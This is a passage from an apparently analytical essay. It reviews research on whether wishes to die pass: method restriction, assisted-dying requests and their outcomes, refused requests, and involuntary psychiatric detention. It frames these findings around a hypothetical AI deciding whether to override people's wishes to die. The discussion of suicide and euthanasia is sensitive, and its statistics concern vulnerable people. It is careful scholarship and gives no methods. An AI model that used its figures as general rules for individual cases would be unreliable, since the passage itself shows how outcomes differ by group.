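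The evidence on methods therefore supports the claim that a delay or an obstacle would prevent many suicides. It gives weaker support to the claim that the people concerned stopped wishing to die, and Kreitman left open what the British figures meant psychologically.

### What the obstacles left open

In all of these cases, people who were determined to die could still act later or in a different way, and some did. Nobody had refused them permission to die or taken away every other option. Nearly 4,000 people in England and Wales died by suicide in 1977, after the poisonous gas had gone.

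The studies are informative only because other methods remained available. When one method disappears and total suicides fall, we learn something about people who had an alternative and did not die by it. If an AI could prevent every suicide, there would be none whether people's wishes were passing or lasting, so we would learn that the AI was effective but nothing about what people wanted.

The results can therefore support a caretaker AI that delays its answer, or that makes dying take more time and effort than one bad night allows, but not one that refuses permanently, because no country or city has tried that. People in these studies ran into an obstacle, but nobody had judged their wish. Hearing an AI say it will never grant a request, however long the wish lasts, is a different experience and could make some people more desperate.

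The difference is greater still for someone who could not end their life without the AI's help, because a refusal would leave them with no other method, unlike a barrier at one bridge.

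## Requests to die made to doctors

The closest real match for someone who asks a caretaker AI to let them die is a patient who asks a doctor for help to die. Several countries and some American states allow assisted dying, which takes two forms. In euthanasia, a doctor ends the life of a patient who has asked for it. In assisted suicide, a doctor writes a prescription that the patient may choose not to use.

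Doctors and officials keep much better records of requests than of wishes. A file may show that a patient withdrew a request, that a doctor refused it, or that the patient died of their illness first. In each case the person may or may not have stopped wanting to die.

### Wishes to die near the end of life

For *Desire for death in the terminally ill* (1995), Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 cancer patients in palliative care. Nearly half (44.5%) had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 (8.5%) had a serious and pervasive desire to die. Ten of those 17 (58.8%) had a depressive disorder, compared with 7.7% of the other patients.

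Two weeks later the researchers managed to interview six people again, and the desire to die had weakened in four of them. They concluded that the desire is closely tied to depression, which doctors can often treat, and that it can decrease over time. Six people is a very small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The desire may also have remained strong in people for whom it weakened. Seven of the 17 had no diagnosed depression, so treating depression would not have been a solution for everyone.

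A few years later, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, measured how much such feelings changed from day to day. They asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day, for as long as they were in hospital, by marking a 100-millimetre line. They then compared ratings made 12 hours, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days apart, and worked out each patient's typical change and largest change.

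Suppose a woman's ratings of her will to live run 70, 72, 68, 71, 35, 69, 70. Her typical change is three or four points and her largest is 36, so her will to live could seem steady or unstable depending on which figure is used. In the real results, too, the typical change was under 10 millimetres for every interval, but the largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over a month.

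Chochinov and colleagues stress the large swings in patients' will to live. Part of their size comes from the method, because the largest of many changes will be big even if patients are only a little careless in marking the line. But a doctor who asks once may happen to ask on an unusual day, which is a good reason to ask several times. The ratings also depended on things that doctors can sometimes improve. The four main predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and their relative importance changed as patients got closer to death.

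These two studies covered people in specialist care, and only 29% of the patients admitted during the 1999 study were both well enough to take part and willing to. In *Attitudes and desires related to euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*, Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) studied a much broader group, interviewing 988 terminally ill outpatients in six parts of the United States twice between March 1996 and July 1997. At the first interview, 10.6% were seriously considering euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. By the second, a few months later, half of this group had changed their minds.

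This is probably the best evidence that a considered wish for assisted dying often passes, but it passed in about half of the patients, well below nine in ten. Almost as many other patients had started to consider it in the meantime, so two opinion polls a few months apart would have found about the same share each time and would not have shown the turnover. Patients with depressive symptoms had about five times the odds of becoming interested, although the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 23.

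Considering assisted dying is also very different from asking for it. By the end of the study, 256 patients had died. According to their caregivers, 14 of them had talked about asking a doctor for euthanasia, and one had died by euthanasia or assisted suicide. Both were illegal in almost all of the country at the time, so most of the patients had no legal way to get either.

Some terminally ill people want to die and to live at the same time, as many survivors of suicide attempts do. In *Exploring the underlying structural mechanisms and whole-person perspectives*, a study of the desire for death among patients with terminal cancer, people who cared for such patients reported that some voiced both wishes together. A few later found things they could still do and value.

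### Prescriptions that patients never use

Since 1997, Oregon has allowed doctors to write a life-ending prescription for adults whose illness will probably kill them within six months, and the state tracks what happens to these patients. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025.

| What happened | People | Share |
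|---|---|---|
| Died by using the prescription | 358 | 56% |
| Did not use it and died of other causes | 100 | 16% |
| Died, but the state does not know whether they used it | 80 | 13% |
| The state knows neither whether they used it nor whether they have died | 99 | 16% |

At least 16% of these people never used the prescription, and the share would be 44% if nobody in the last two rows ever does. Some people take a long time to decide, and 42 of those who used a prescription in 2025 had received it in an earlier year. The proportion that the state could confirm as unused was also 16% in 2024.

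Patients can leave these prescriptions unused without having changed their minds. Some may die of their illness sooner than expected, or become too weak or confused to act on a decision they never gave up. Others may have wanted the prescription as a safeguard, to use only if things became unbearable, which never happened. Only patients who first meant to use the prescription and then decided against it have changed their minds in the sense the argument needs. Oregon's figures do not give people's reasons for leaving a prescription unused, so we cannot tell from them how many patients did this.

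Patients' concerns suggest that many want the prescription as a safeguard. Doctors reported that 89% of the 400 people who used a prescription in 2025 were concerned about losing autonomy, and 37% about pain or its control. People who mostly want control over how they die could be content to have the option and never use it. But these figures cover only people who used a prescription, and those who didn't may have had different concerns.

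Patients often die of their illness before a request can be carried out. *Process and Outcomes of Euthanasia Requests Under the Belgian Act on Euthanasia* asked Belgian doctors about the most recent euthanasia request they had received. Doctors had carried out 48% of the requests and refused 5%. In 23% of cases the patient had died first, more than twice the 10% in which the patient had withdrawn the request. Only 34% of the doctors replied, and they described cases from memory, but the resulting errors would have to be large for withdrawals to have outnumbered these deaths.

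### Requests on psychiatric grounds

Patients who ask to die because of mental illness usually have years left to live, so the wish has time to change and researchers have time to see whether it does. Dutch and Belgian law allow such requests, and two studies give the most detailed counts of their outcomes.

In *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (2015), Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues reviewed the files of 100 psychiatric outpatients who asked for euthanasia between October 2007 and December 2011. The patients' average age was 47, and most were women. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests and carried out 35. By the end of 2012, six other patients had died by suicide, two had died in other ways, and 57 were alive.

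Eight patients postponed or cancelled the procedure after doctors had accepted their requests. According to the study, having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. The group is small and the explanation comes from their doctors' files, but it fits what the women in the Toronto interviews said about keeping suicide in the back of their minds as an option. It is also hard to simply count these eight patients' wishes as passing, since they might not have been able to put off dying if their doctors had refused.

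*Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) concerns a much younger group. Its records come from the Expertise Centre for Euthanasia, a Dutch organisation that assesses patients who cannot get assistance in dying from their own doctor. Between 2012 and mid-2021 the centre received 444 applications on psychiatric grounds from people under 24. The study covers the 397 that were closed by December 2022, which came from 353 people with an average age of just under 21.

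| Outcome | Belgium, 100 requests | Netherlands, 397 applications from people under 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Died by euthanasia or assisted suicide | 35 | 12 (3.0%) |
| Accepted but not carried out by the end of the study | 13, of whom 8 had postponed or cancelled | not given |
| Refused | not given separately; 52 requests were never accepted | 178 (44.8%) |
| Withdrawn by the patient | not given separately, apart from the 8 above | 188 (47.3%) |
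| Died by suicide | 6, by the end of 2012 | 17 (4.3%), during the procedure only |

Two more of the Dutch applicants died during the procedure, of what Dutch rules class as natural causes.

The acceptance rates are so far apart that the two groups are unlikely to have much in common. They differ in age, and Schweren and colleagues note that doctors in the Netherlands accept psychiatric requests more often from adults than from young people. The Belgian patients had also come to a single outpatient setting, which may have attracted people whose own doctors already took their requests seriously.

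In the Dutch study, 47% of applications ended with the patient withdrawing, but this is uncertain support for the claim that about half of these wishes pass. Of the 188 withdrawals, 101 came before the application was complete. Schweren and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may have been helped by treatment or a change in their circumstances, while others may have been unable to cope with the paperwork, part of which depended on their doctors. Privacy rules kept the researchers from seeing the reasons. Also, 39 people applied more than once, and at least 44 applications came from someone whose earlier one had ended in withdrawal or refusal.

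The share of applications with a lasting wish to die behind them could be anywhere from 8% to far above 53%. Both figures assume that the wish had lasted in the 31 cases that ended in the applicant's death, which is generous for some of the suicides. The share would be 8% if everyone who withdrew or was refused by the centre had stopped wishing to die, and 53% if only those who withdrew had stopped. It could be far higher if many of those who withdrew still wished to die but gave up because of the forms. The study cannot narrow this range, because the researchers could not trace anyone after their file closed.

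Refusals don't show that doctors thought the wish would pass, either. Nearly all of them (174 of 178) came after the first interview with a psychiatrist. Schweren and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study of why the centre refuses psychiatric requests, in which 57% of refusals were made because the patient had a reasonable alternative to dying, and 32% because the suffering wasn't both unbearable and beyond remedy. These are judgements about treatment, which a doctor can make even when the patient has wanted to die for twenty years.

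The 12 young people whose requests the centre granted had mostly been ill since childhood. They had first seen a mental health professional at a median age of 9, and each had tried several kinds of treatment. Eleven had attempted suicide before they applied, with a median age of 14 and a half at the first attempt. A follow-up study that counted only suicides would therefore have grouped these eleven with the survivors whose wish to die passed. Such cases are few compared with the thousands of people in the pooled studies, but their number grows wherever assisted dying becomes more common.

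### People whom doctors turned down

In *Wish for euthanasia persists for at least one year* (2021), Van den Ende and two co-authors studied whether the wish fades after a refusal. They followed 66 patients for a year after the Expertise Centre declined their request, with questionnaires at three, six and twelve months. More than half (58%) suffered from an accumulation of complaints of old age, such as failing sight or mobility, with no single fatal disease.

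Fifteen of the 66 patients died within the year, three of them by suicide. Almost all of those alive at the end of the year still wanted help to die, and they were often not doing well.

Three suicides are too few to give a reliable rate. The persistence of the wish is harder to dismiss, and it is almost the opposite of what the American survey found. The two groups of patients differ in a way that would produce this contrast. Emanuel's team counted anyone seriously considering assisted dying, including people who had never mentioned it to a doctor. The Dutch patients had asked their own doctor, been refused, asked a national centre, and been refused again. Anyone whose wish was going to lapse in a few months had probably dropped out by then.

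But the study was small, and people who felt better may have been less inclined to keep filling in questionnaires about dying. A great many would have to have dropped out for that reason, though, to bring the true share down from "almost all" to half. The study also can't show whether the wish would have lasted if the patients had received more help, and a refusal may change how somebody feels. No one seems to have published a newer follow-up of people whose requests doctors refused, and there is none at all for young psychiatric patients.

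Pasman, Willems and Onwuteaka-Philipsen, in *Wat gebeurt er nadat een euthanasieverzoek is afgewezen?* ("What happens after a euthanasia request is refused?"), warn that a refusal can leave the mistaken impression that the wish to die was a passing one. A patient who stops asking because they see nothing to gain by it can look to the doctor like one who has recovered. The paper advises doctors to bring the subject up again at a later appointment and to stay open about it afterwards.

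### Choosing the group to compare with

People who ask doctors to help them die differ from the people in studies of suicide attempts in nearly every way that could affect how long a wish to die lasts.

| Group | Age | Illness | Time taken | Who examined the wish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of suicide attempts | All ages | Often psychiatric, sometimes none on record | Often minutes from decision to act, sometimes after years of earlier thoughts | Nobody |
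| Oregon patients who used a prescription in 2025 | Median 76 | Terminal, 61% with cancer | Median of 24 days from first request to death | Two doctors |
| Belgian psychiatric patients | Average 47 | Mostly depression or personality disorder | At least one month by law | Several doctors, including a psychiatrist |
| Dutch psychiatric applicants under 24 | Average 21 | Often several psychiatric disorders, among those who died | Median of 41 months from application to death, for the 12 whose requests the centre granted | A psychiatrist, then a full assessment |
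| Dutch patients whose requests the centre refused | Mostly older people | Often an accumulation of complaints of old age | At least a year after the refusal, for most | Their own doctor, then the centre |

The groups also overlap. A 22-year-old who has survived two attempts and then applies to the Expertise Centre belongs in both the first and fourth rows.

A man of 82 with heart failure and arthritis asked his own doctor for euthanasia and then the national centre, and both refused. An AI's estimate of whether he will still wish to die in a year depends heavily on which group it compares him with, even though the facts about him stay the same. If it treats him as one more person who has wished to die and uses attempt survivors, of whom at most about one in ten later die by suicide, it will guess that his wish will probably have gone. If it uses terminally ill Americans who were considering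 assisted dying, it will put the chance that he still wishes to die at about half. If it uses the 66 Dutch patients, it will conclude that he will almost certainly still want to die.

The last group is plainly the best match for him. An overall average would mislead about him even if every study behind it were perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a city tell someone during the year that they want to die. Of these, 900 are in an acute crisis, and the wish lasts a year in a tenth of them. The other 100 have made repeated requests to doctors, and it lasts in nine-tenths of them. That makes 90 lasting wishes in each group, or 18% overall. An AI that applied the 18% to everyone would put the chance of a lasting wish at a fifth of its true value for someone who had asked doctors repeatedly, and at nearly twice its true value for someone in a crisis.

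Even among people who ask doctors to help them die, outcomes differ greatly by illness. Maessen, Veldink and colleagues (2014) followed 102 Dutch patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body, and sent them questionnaires every three months until they died. Thirty-one per cent asked for euthanasia or assisted suicide, and 69% of those who asked eventually died that way. Among the young Dutch psychiatric applicants, 3% of applications ended in an assisted death. Most of that gap reflects what doctors were willing to grant, but the wish also lasted until death in at least two-thirds of the ALS patients who made a request. No study of attempt survivors has found the wish to die lasting in a share close to that. A doctor who assumed that an ALS patient's wish would pass would usually be wrong.

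Closely matched groups are small. The best group for the 82-year-old man has 66 people, and the best group for a 20-year-old applicant whose request a doctor might grant has 12. An AI with records on millions of people could do better than any researcher has, but only if someone had kept following up with the people whose requests were refused or withdrawn.

### What waiting periods already filter out

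All these systems test whether a wish lasts before anyone acts on it. In Belgium, a competent patient must make a repeated, well-considered and voluntary request (Vandenberghe, 2025, *Lessons from Belgium*). If the patient isn't close to death, at least a month must pass between the written request and the euthanasia, and three independent doctors take part in the evaluation. The month's wait and the extra consultations, one of them with a psychiatrist, go beyond what the law requires for terminally ill patients, according to *Ghent University Hospital's protocol regarding the procedure concerning euthanasia and psychological suffering*.

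Dutch law sets no fixed waiting period for euthanasia or assisted suicide. The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor and patient must also agree that there is no reasonable alternative, and an independent doctor must see the patient and report in writing. Among young psychiatric patients who died by euthanasia or assisted suicide, the median time from application to death was 41 months, and the shortest was a little over two months.

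Oregon's law normally requires a wait after the first request, but since 2020 doctors have been able to waive it for patients who would probably die within 15 days. In 2025 they did so for 193 people, or 30% of those who received a prescription. That is understandable, because if a patient dies during the wait, the effect is the same as a refusal. But it means these requests were granted without the wait that tests whether a wish to die lasts.

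A month's wait is long enough to screen out wishes that belong to a single crisis, since periods of strong suicidal thinking in the phone surveys lasted only hours on average. It works less well for wishes that keep coming back. A man who wants to die every few evenings can write his request on one bad evening and confirm it on another five weeks later, and his wish will look constant in the records. Patients are most likely to ask when they feel worst, so the doctor needs to raise the subject on good days too.

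Many patients can apparently tell a persistent death wish from a suicidal crisis. Schweren and colleagues cite Dutch interviews in which people with persistent death wishes described those wishes as stable and well considered, and their suicidal episodes as a loss of control that came with feeling trapped. If that is right, a history of suicidal crises doesn't show that a request to die comes from another crisis, and an assessor has to find out which kind of wish is behind the request.

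The filter poses a problem for the argument from changed minds. The nine-in-ten figure describes people at the start, before any wish has had time to lapse. Applying it to someone who has made the same request to several doctors over three years counts the lapsed wishes twice, because the filter has already removed them.

Critics of these laws mostly accept this and see the main problem elsewhere. *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s* (Dutch News, April 2026) reported that child psychiatrists in the Netherlands wanted a halt to some euthanasia for people under 25. The literature that Schweren and colleagues review gives several reasons for particular caution with young people. Their lives and circumstances are still changing, the parts of the brain involved in decisions are still maturing, and a physically healthy 20-year-old may live through decades in which new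 treatments appear. These reasons concern whether the illness will last, rather than whether the wish will pass within weeks. A patient can steadily want to die for four years because of an illness that lifts in the fifth.

A related complaint is that procedure has replaced judgement. Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (2026), a critical commentary, says people understood the 2002 Dutch law as covering terminal physical illness, though its text relied on rules of due care and did not restrict eligibility by diagnosis. A doctor can follow every rule and still be wrong about the prognosis. The Oregon figures raise a similar doubt about depression. Of the 400 people who used a prescription in 2025, doctors had referred only two for psychiatric evaluation, whereas the 1995 cancer study found depression in more than half of the patients with a serious desire to die.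 The comparison is a little unfair, because the count excludes patients who didn't qualify because a psychiatrist judged them unfit to decide. Even so, two out of 400 is very low if the aim is to find treatable depression.

Defenders of the current screening reply that it is strict enough and that longer waits also harm patients. Marcel Mennen chairs the KEA Foundation, which supports people who seek euthanasia on psychiatric grounds, and his own daughter died by suicide at 31. He called the psychiatrists' proposal paternalistic and pointed out that the guidelines already demand extra caution with young patients. NL Times quotes him asking "whether you should make someone wait that long", since a 22-year-old may already have suffered for ten years. He could add that such cases are few. From 2023 to 2025, doctors carried out euthanasia on psychiatric grounds for 28 people under 25, with a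 peak of 13 in 2024, while the yearly total for all ages and illnesses was above 10,000.

Dutch clinicians are divided along much the same lines. Undark's *The Pursuit of Death on Psychiatric Grounds* (2025) found some who wanted further safeguards, such as a higher minimum age, and others who wanted fewer barriers. Both groups can cite the Dutch study, in which 17 young people died by suicide while their application was open and 12 received the help to die they had asked for. Those who want fewer barriers can argue that the procedure failed the 17 by taking so long. Schweren and colleagues conclude instead that young applicants are at extremely high risk of suicide and need prevention while they wait. The study can't show how many of the 17 would have withdrawn, recovered or qualified if they had lived.

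Ten years of suffering, Mennen's strongest point, shows that the illness has lasted, and usually that the wish has too. It is weaker evidence that neither will ever change, particularly if the treatment was poor, and Schweren and colleagues say they can't tell from their files whether the patients received the best care. A longer wait would test whether the wish lasts, but it would test whether the illness can improve only if somebody treated it during that time.

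## What happens to people whose wish is overridden

A patient whose doctor refuses to help them die is still free to go home, but doctors can also override a wish to die by detaining the person in a psychiatric hospital. Follow-up studies of survivors combine people who were detained, people who accepted help and people who got none, so they don't show the effect of compulsion itself. Researchers have therefore asked detained patients what they later think of their detention, and have tried to estimate whether detention keeps people alive.

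### The thank-you theory

In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the thank-you theory of compulsory treatment. His test, as quoted by a reviewer in *Book Reviews*, was whether a reasonable person with the same illness and suffering would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with a known range of results in similar cases. Others have argued more simply that patients who refuse hospital will later be grateful for being overruled, which researchers can test by asking them.

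Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, describe two early studies of whether patients change their minds about needing hospitalization, both with biased samples. In one, researchers picked 35 patients who strongly objected to their detention and found that they objected less near discharge, but extreme opinions tend to soften with time anyway. In the other, researchers interviewed 104 state hospital patients and reached only 60 of them again, who were more likely than the rest to have done well.

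Gardner's team interviewed 433 patients at two hospitals, in Pennsylvania and Virginia, within two days of admission. About a month after discharge, they interviewed 270 of them again. Of the 64 who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it (5%) now said they hadn't.

But the 52% figure overstates support for the thank-you theory, because some of the 64 patients had entered hospital voluntarily despite seeing no need for it. Among those whom doctors had committed, only 39% changed their minds. Patients who felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45) than those who didn't (13 of 18).

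The 52% leaves out patients who never gave a second answer, and including them could change it substantially. About 104 of the original 433 patients had said they didn't need hospital, and about 40 of those 104 never gave a second answer. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the share would be 32%, and if all of them had, it would be 70%. The missing patients resembled the others in age, diagnosis and first opinion, so the true figure is probably not near either extreme.

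Even the patients who changed their minds did not seem thankful. Their ratings of coercion and fair treatment were about the same as at admission. Gardner and colleagues concluded that "thank you" is a somewhat misleading name for the theory, since a person can think that hospital was necessary and still resent how they got there. They also suspected that some patients had been ambivalent from the start but wouldn't admit it while others were pressing them to go in. If so, some of the 52% hadn't changed their minds.

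### Detained patients in Europe

Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues ran a much larger test in 11 European countries, reported in *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*. They interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission and later asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Any score above 5 counted as finding it right. Researchers in England used the same scale with patients from 22 hospitals and followed them for a year.

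| Study | When patients answered | How many answered | Share of the target group who answered | Found the admission right or necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | About a month after discharge | 64 who had first seen no need for it | 62% of those interviewed at admission | 52% |
| Priebe and colleagues | One month after admission | 1,809 | About 39% of those eligible | 55% |
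| Priebe and colleagues | Three months after admission | 1,613 | About 35% of those eligible | 63% |
| English hospitals | One year after admission | 396 | 25% of those eligible | 40% |

Nearly all of the rise from 55% to 63% could come from unhappy patients dropping out, rather than from patients coming to approve with time. Over the two months, the number who found the admission right rose only from about 995 to about 1,016, while the number who didn't find it right fell by about 217 and 196 people stopped answering. Those who stayed were similar to the original group in age, diagnosis and severity of symptoms, but that doesn't show that the dropouts held the same opinions.

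Approval may not keep rising either. In 20 English hospitals outside Priebe's main sample, 45% approved after one month and 50% after three months. The English figure after a year was 40%. Different patients answered each time, so this isn't firm evidence that approval fell.

The results also varied between countries, from 46% to 86% at three months. Views were most favourable in Slovakia and Germany, whose laws protect detained patients' rights most, and least favourable in England, whose law protects them least. Priebe and colleagues call this comparison speculative, and it doesn't explain many of the differences between countries. If it is right, whether patients are thankful depends partly on how doctors override them, not only on whether they were ill.

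Most of the patients in these studies had not been detained over a wish to die. In Europe, 62% had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and in England only about a quarter of those interviewed were in hospital because of a risk to themselves. English patients who had thought they were a risk to themselves were somewhat more likely to approve of their detention later, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for other factors. So even the best figures are only a rough guide to how someone would feel about being stopped from dying.

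Katsakou and colleagues (2011) found that patients who thought their involuntary admission was wrong believed that less coercive help would have been enough, and saw detention as a lasting threat to their independence. Patients with mixed views accepted that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but they also thought that help in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have worked. So patients can be glad that others intervened without believing that force was necessary.

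### Whether detention keeps people alive

Detained patients who died cannot be asked whether they were thankful, so we need separate evidence on whether detention helps people survive. The simplest figures look bad for hospitals, because the suicide rate among patients admitted with suicidal thoughts or behaviour is highest in the three months after they leave, according to *Risk for Suicidal Behavior After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2023).

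The high suicide rate after psychiatric discharge doesn't show that hospital caused the deaths. People who have just left a cardiac ward die of heart disease more often than their neighbours do, because doctors admitted them for heart disease. Psychiatric hospitals likewise admit people who seem likely to die by suicide. The rate after discharge would be high whether the stay had raised their risk, lowered it temporarily or made no difference. The useful comparison is with equally suicidal people who weren't admitted, but they are hard to find, because a doctor who admits one patient and sends another home has usually noticed a difference between them.

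Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way around this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there reports that a person is dangerous because of mental illness, an emergency doctor examines the person and decides whether to detain them for up to five days. The next free doctor usually takes the most urgent case, so the doctor a patient gets is largely a matter of luck. Doctors near the lenient end of the range detained 64% of the people they examined, while those near the strict end detained 93%.

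Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict doctor and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor detains 900 and the lenient doctor 600. Within three months, 20 of the strict doctor's patients die, compared with 17 of the lenient doctor's. The 3 extra deaths among 300 extra detentions suggest that detention raised the risk of death by one percentage point for those 300 patients. Economists call this an instrumental variable method. It works a little like a trial in which a coin toss decides who is detained, but the estimate applies only to borderline patients, whom one doctor would detain and another would release.

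The study covered 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 whom doctors examined for the first time between 2014 and 2023. About 43% were borderline cases. Without detention, about 1.1% of the borderline patients would have died by suicide or drug overdose within three months. Detention raised that risk by an estimated 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.8, nearly doubling it. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime.

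This result is important because it reverses what most people would expect, but there are several reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- The count of deaths includes accidental overdoses, so the study doesn't show that suicides doubled, or even that they rose.
- The main estimate appears to leave out deaths that followed a criminal charge. When the researchers counted all the deaths, the increase fell to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Two other versions of the method also gave smaller increases that could be due to chance.
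- The result says nothing about people whom every doctor would detain, and they include those in the most obvious danger.
- Doctors in the county detained 78% of the people they examined, perhaps partly because of a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Borderline patients there may be less ill than borderline patients in places that detain fewer people.

The paper's text also mistakenly gives the extra risk from a ten-point rise in a doctor's tendency to detain as 0.98 points, but the figure in its table is about 0.08.

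In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts the method's assumptions that patients reach doctors at random and that doctors affect what happens to patients only by detaining them. The researchers answer the first doubt fairly well by showing that patients' recorded characteristics helped to predict whether they would be detained but not whether they would get a strict doctor. Strict doctors' patients could still differ in unrecorded ways, though assigning patients by queue makes this unlikely.

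The second doubt is harder to answer because it concerns an assumption that, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can test directly. They point out that a different team treats patients once they are admitted, but the emergency doctor is the last one to speak to those who go home. If lenient doctors are also better at calming people or arranging help, their patients would do better for reasons other than avoiding detention. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* calls the study a landmark, which seems generous for preliminary findings with such a fragile estimate of deaths.

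A plausible explanation for the harm is that detained patients earned about $1,100 less in the following quarter and slightly more of them ended up in homeless shelters. They were no more likely than released patients to use outpatient care afterwards. Doctors usually referred the patients they released to voluntary outpatient services, so the study compares compulsion with an offer of help rather than with no help.

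### Who benefits from hospital

An average effect can hide opposite effects in different patients. Ross and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in a much larger set of records, using machine learning to compare American veterans who were hospitalized with similar veterans who weren't. Sahai-Siddiqui's *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts* reports that the records covered 196,610 emergency and urgent care visits between 2010 and 2015 by veterans with suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt.

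According to U.S. Medicine's *No Benefit From Hospital Stay for Some Suicidal Veterans*, hospitalization was associated with a lower average risk of another attempt for people who had just made one. It was not associated with a lower risk for people whose attempt was less recent, or who had suicidal thoughts but no recent attempt. HMP Global Learning Network's *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some* reports that hospitalization was associated with a lower risk for 20 to 40% of patients and a higher risk for another group, possibly as large as 40%. Ross and colleagues estimated that an admission rule fitted to each patient could cut suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%.

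These estimates depend on the records containing everything that led doctors to admit one person and not another. The records are surely incomplete, and the researchers list this kind of confounding among the study's limitations. A doctor may admit a veteran because of something in his manner that isn't recorded, which would make hospital look worse than it is. The study also counted non-fatal attempts and covered psychiatric hospitalisation in general, not compulsory admission specifically. The results from Emanuel's team are better protected against hidden differences between patients, but the team studied a narrower group and can say far less about who benefits.

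The two results are compatible. If hospital helps people in the hours after an attempt but has little effect on many others or does them some harm, a county that detains nearly four in five of those it examines will probably detain a good many whom it doesn't help. A Californian study that Emanuel and colleagues cite is consistent with this. It followed people who had come to emergency departments after self-harm and, after adjusting for recorded differences, found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk".

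Some research has found that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. That could be an effect of the coercion, but the people who most want to die probably also resist admission hardest.

This evidence counts against the argument from changed minds where it assumes that overriding a wish to die is the safe choice whenever there is doubt. Someone who leaves an emergency room with an appointment and a job to go to on Monday may be in less danger than the same person would be after five days on a locked ward. The evidence doesn't count against a short intervention just after an attempt, which the veterans' data support.

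### What people stop saying

Fear of detention is also a common reason people hide suicidal thoughts. Emanuel and colleagues quote Dainius Pūras, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on the right to health, who wrote in 2017 that compulsory treatment has made many people "fearful of seeking help within mainstream mental health services". This is an official's judgement rather than a measurement, and the Pennsylvania study couldn't test it because people who never tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts don't reach the emergency room.

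Concealment affects more than the person who stays silent, because it can distort the evidence that justifies overriding people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a city wish to die, and that the wish will pass within a month for half of them and last for the rest. At first everyone tells a doctor, and the doctors' records correctly show that half of such wishes pass.

Then the city starts detaining people who disclose a wish to die. In response, 400 people with a lasting wish and 100 with a passing one stop talking about it. The records now cover 400 passing wishes and 100 lasting ones, so 80% of wishes seem to pass. Nobody's wish has changed, but the case for detention looks much stronger. If the city responds by detaining people more readily, more of them will hide their wishes. Half of the people who wish to die are already no longer in touch with anyone who could help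 them.

People who have wished to die for years seem more likely to hide it than people in a sudden crisis, because they have had more time to find out what happens when they say so, and many have already been in hospital. If people in a sudden crisis hid it more, the distortion would run the other way. Patients who pretend to have recovered so that they can go home would also make suicidal wishes look more temporary than they are, because their wishes are recorded as having passed.

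Gardner's team reduced this problem by using interviewers who had no power over the patients. The interviewers told patients they were researchers, not hospital staff, and promised to keep their answers confidential. By the second interview, the patients were also living at home and under no legal pressure to accept treatment. The interviewers believed the answers were candid.

A caretaker AI couldn't easily offer that separation, because it would both hear the request and decide on it. A woman who feared it would refuse her might describe her wish as steadier than it was, and one who feared it would intervene might not mention her wish at all. The AI's records of earlier requests would contain both kinds of error, and it couldn't assume that they cancelled out.

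## Whether a later change of mind shows an earlier mistake

Suppose an AI's records contained none of these errors, and it knew for certain that a woman's wish to die would pass within a year if she stayed alive. It would still have to show that her present wish is mistaken, because a later change of mind doesn't prove that on its own.

Many feelings pass without having been mistakes. A widow's grief usually eases, but that doesn't show she misjudged her loss. People also stop being angry about a betrayal, or fall out of love, without having been wrong to feel as they did. We judge such feelings by whether they fitted the situation at the time.

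If a wish were mistaken just because it passed, passing wishes to live would be mistaken too. The will to live of cancer patients in palliative care can swing widely within a month. Some of them must have had a strong will to live that soon weakened, and nobody would call that earlier will a mistake. So anyone who thinks a passing wish to die is a mistake needs to identify something else about it that isn't true of a passing wish to live.

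### Brandt on depression

A later change of mind most plausibly shows an earlier mistake when something was distorting the person's judgement and the wish passed because the distortion did. Brandt, in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide*, thought depression could distort judgement in this way. His test compares shorter and longer futures, so nobody has to know what being dead is like to apply it.

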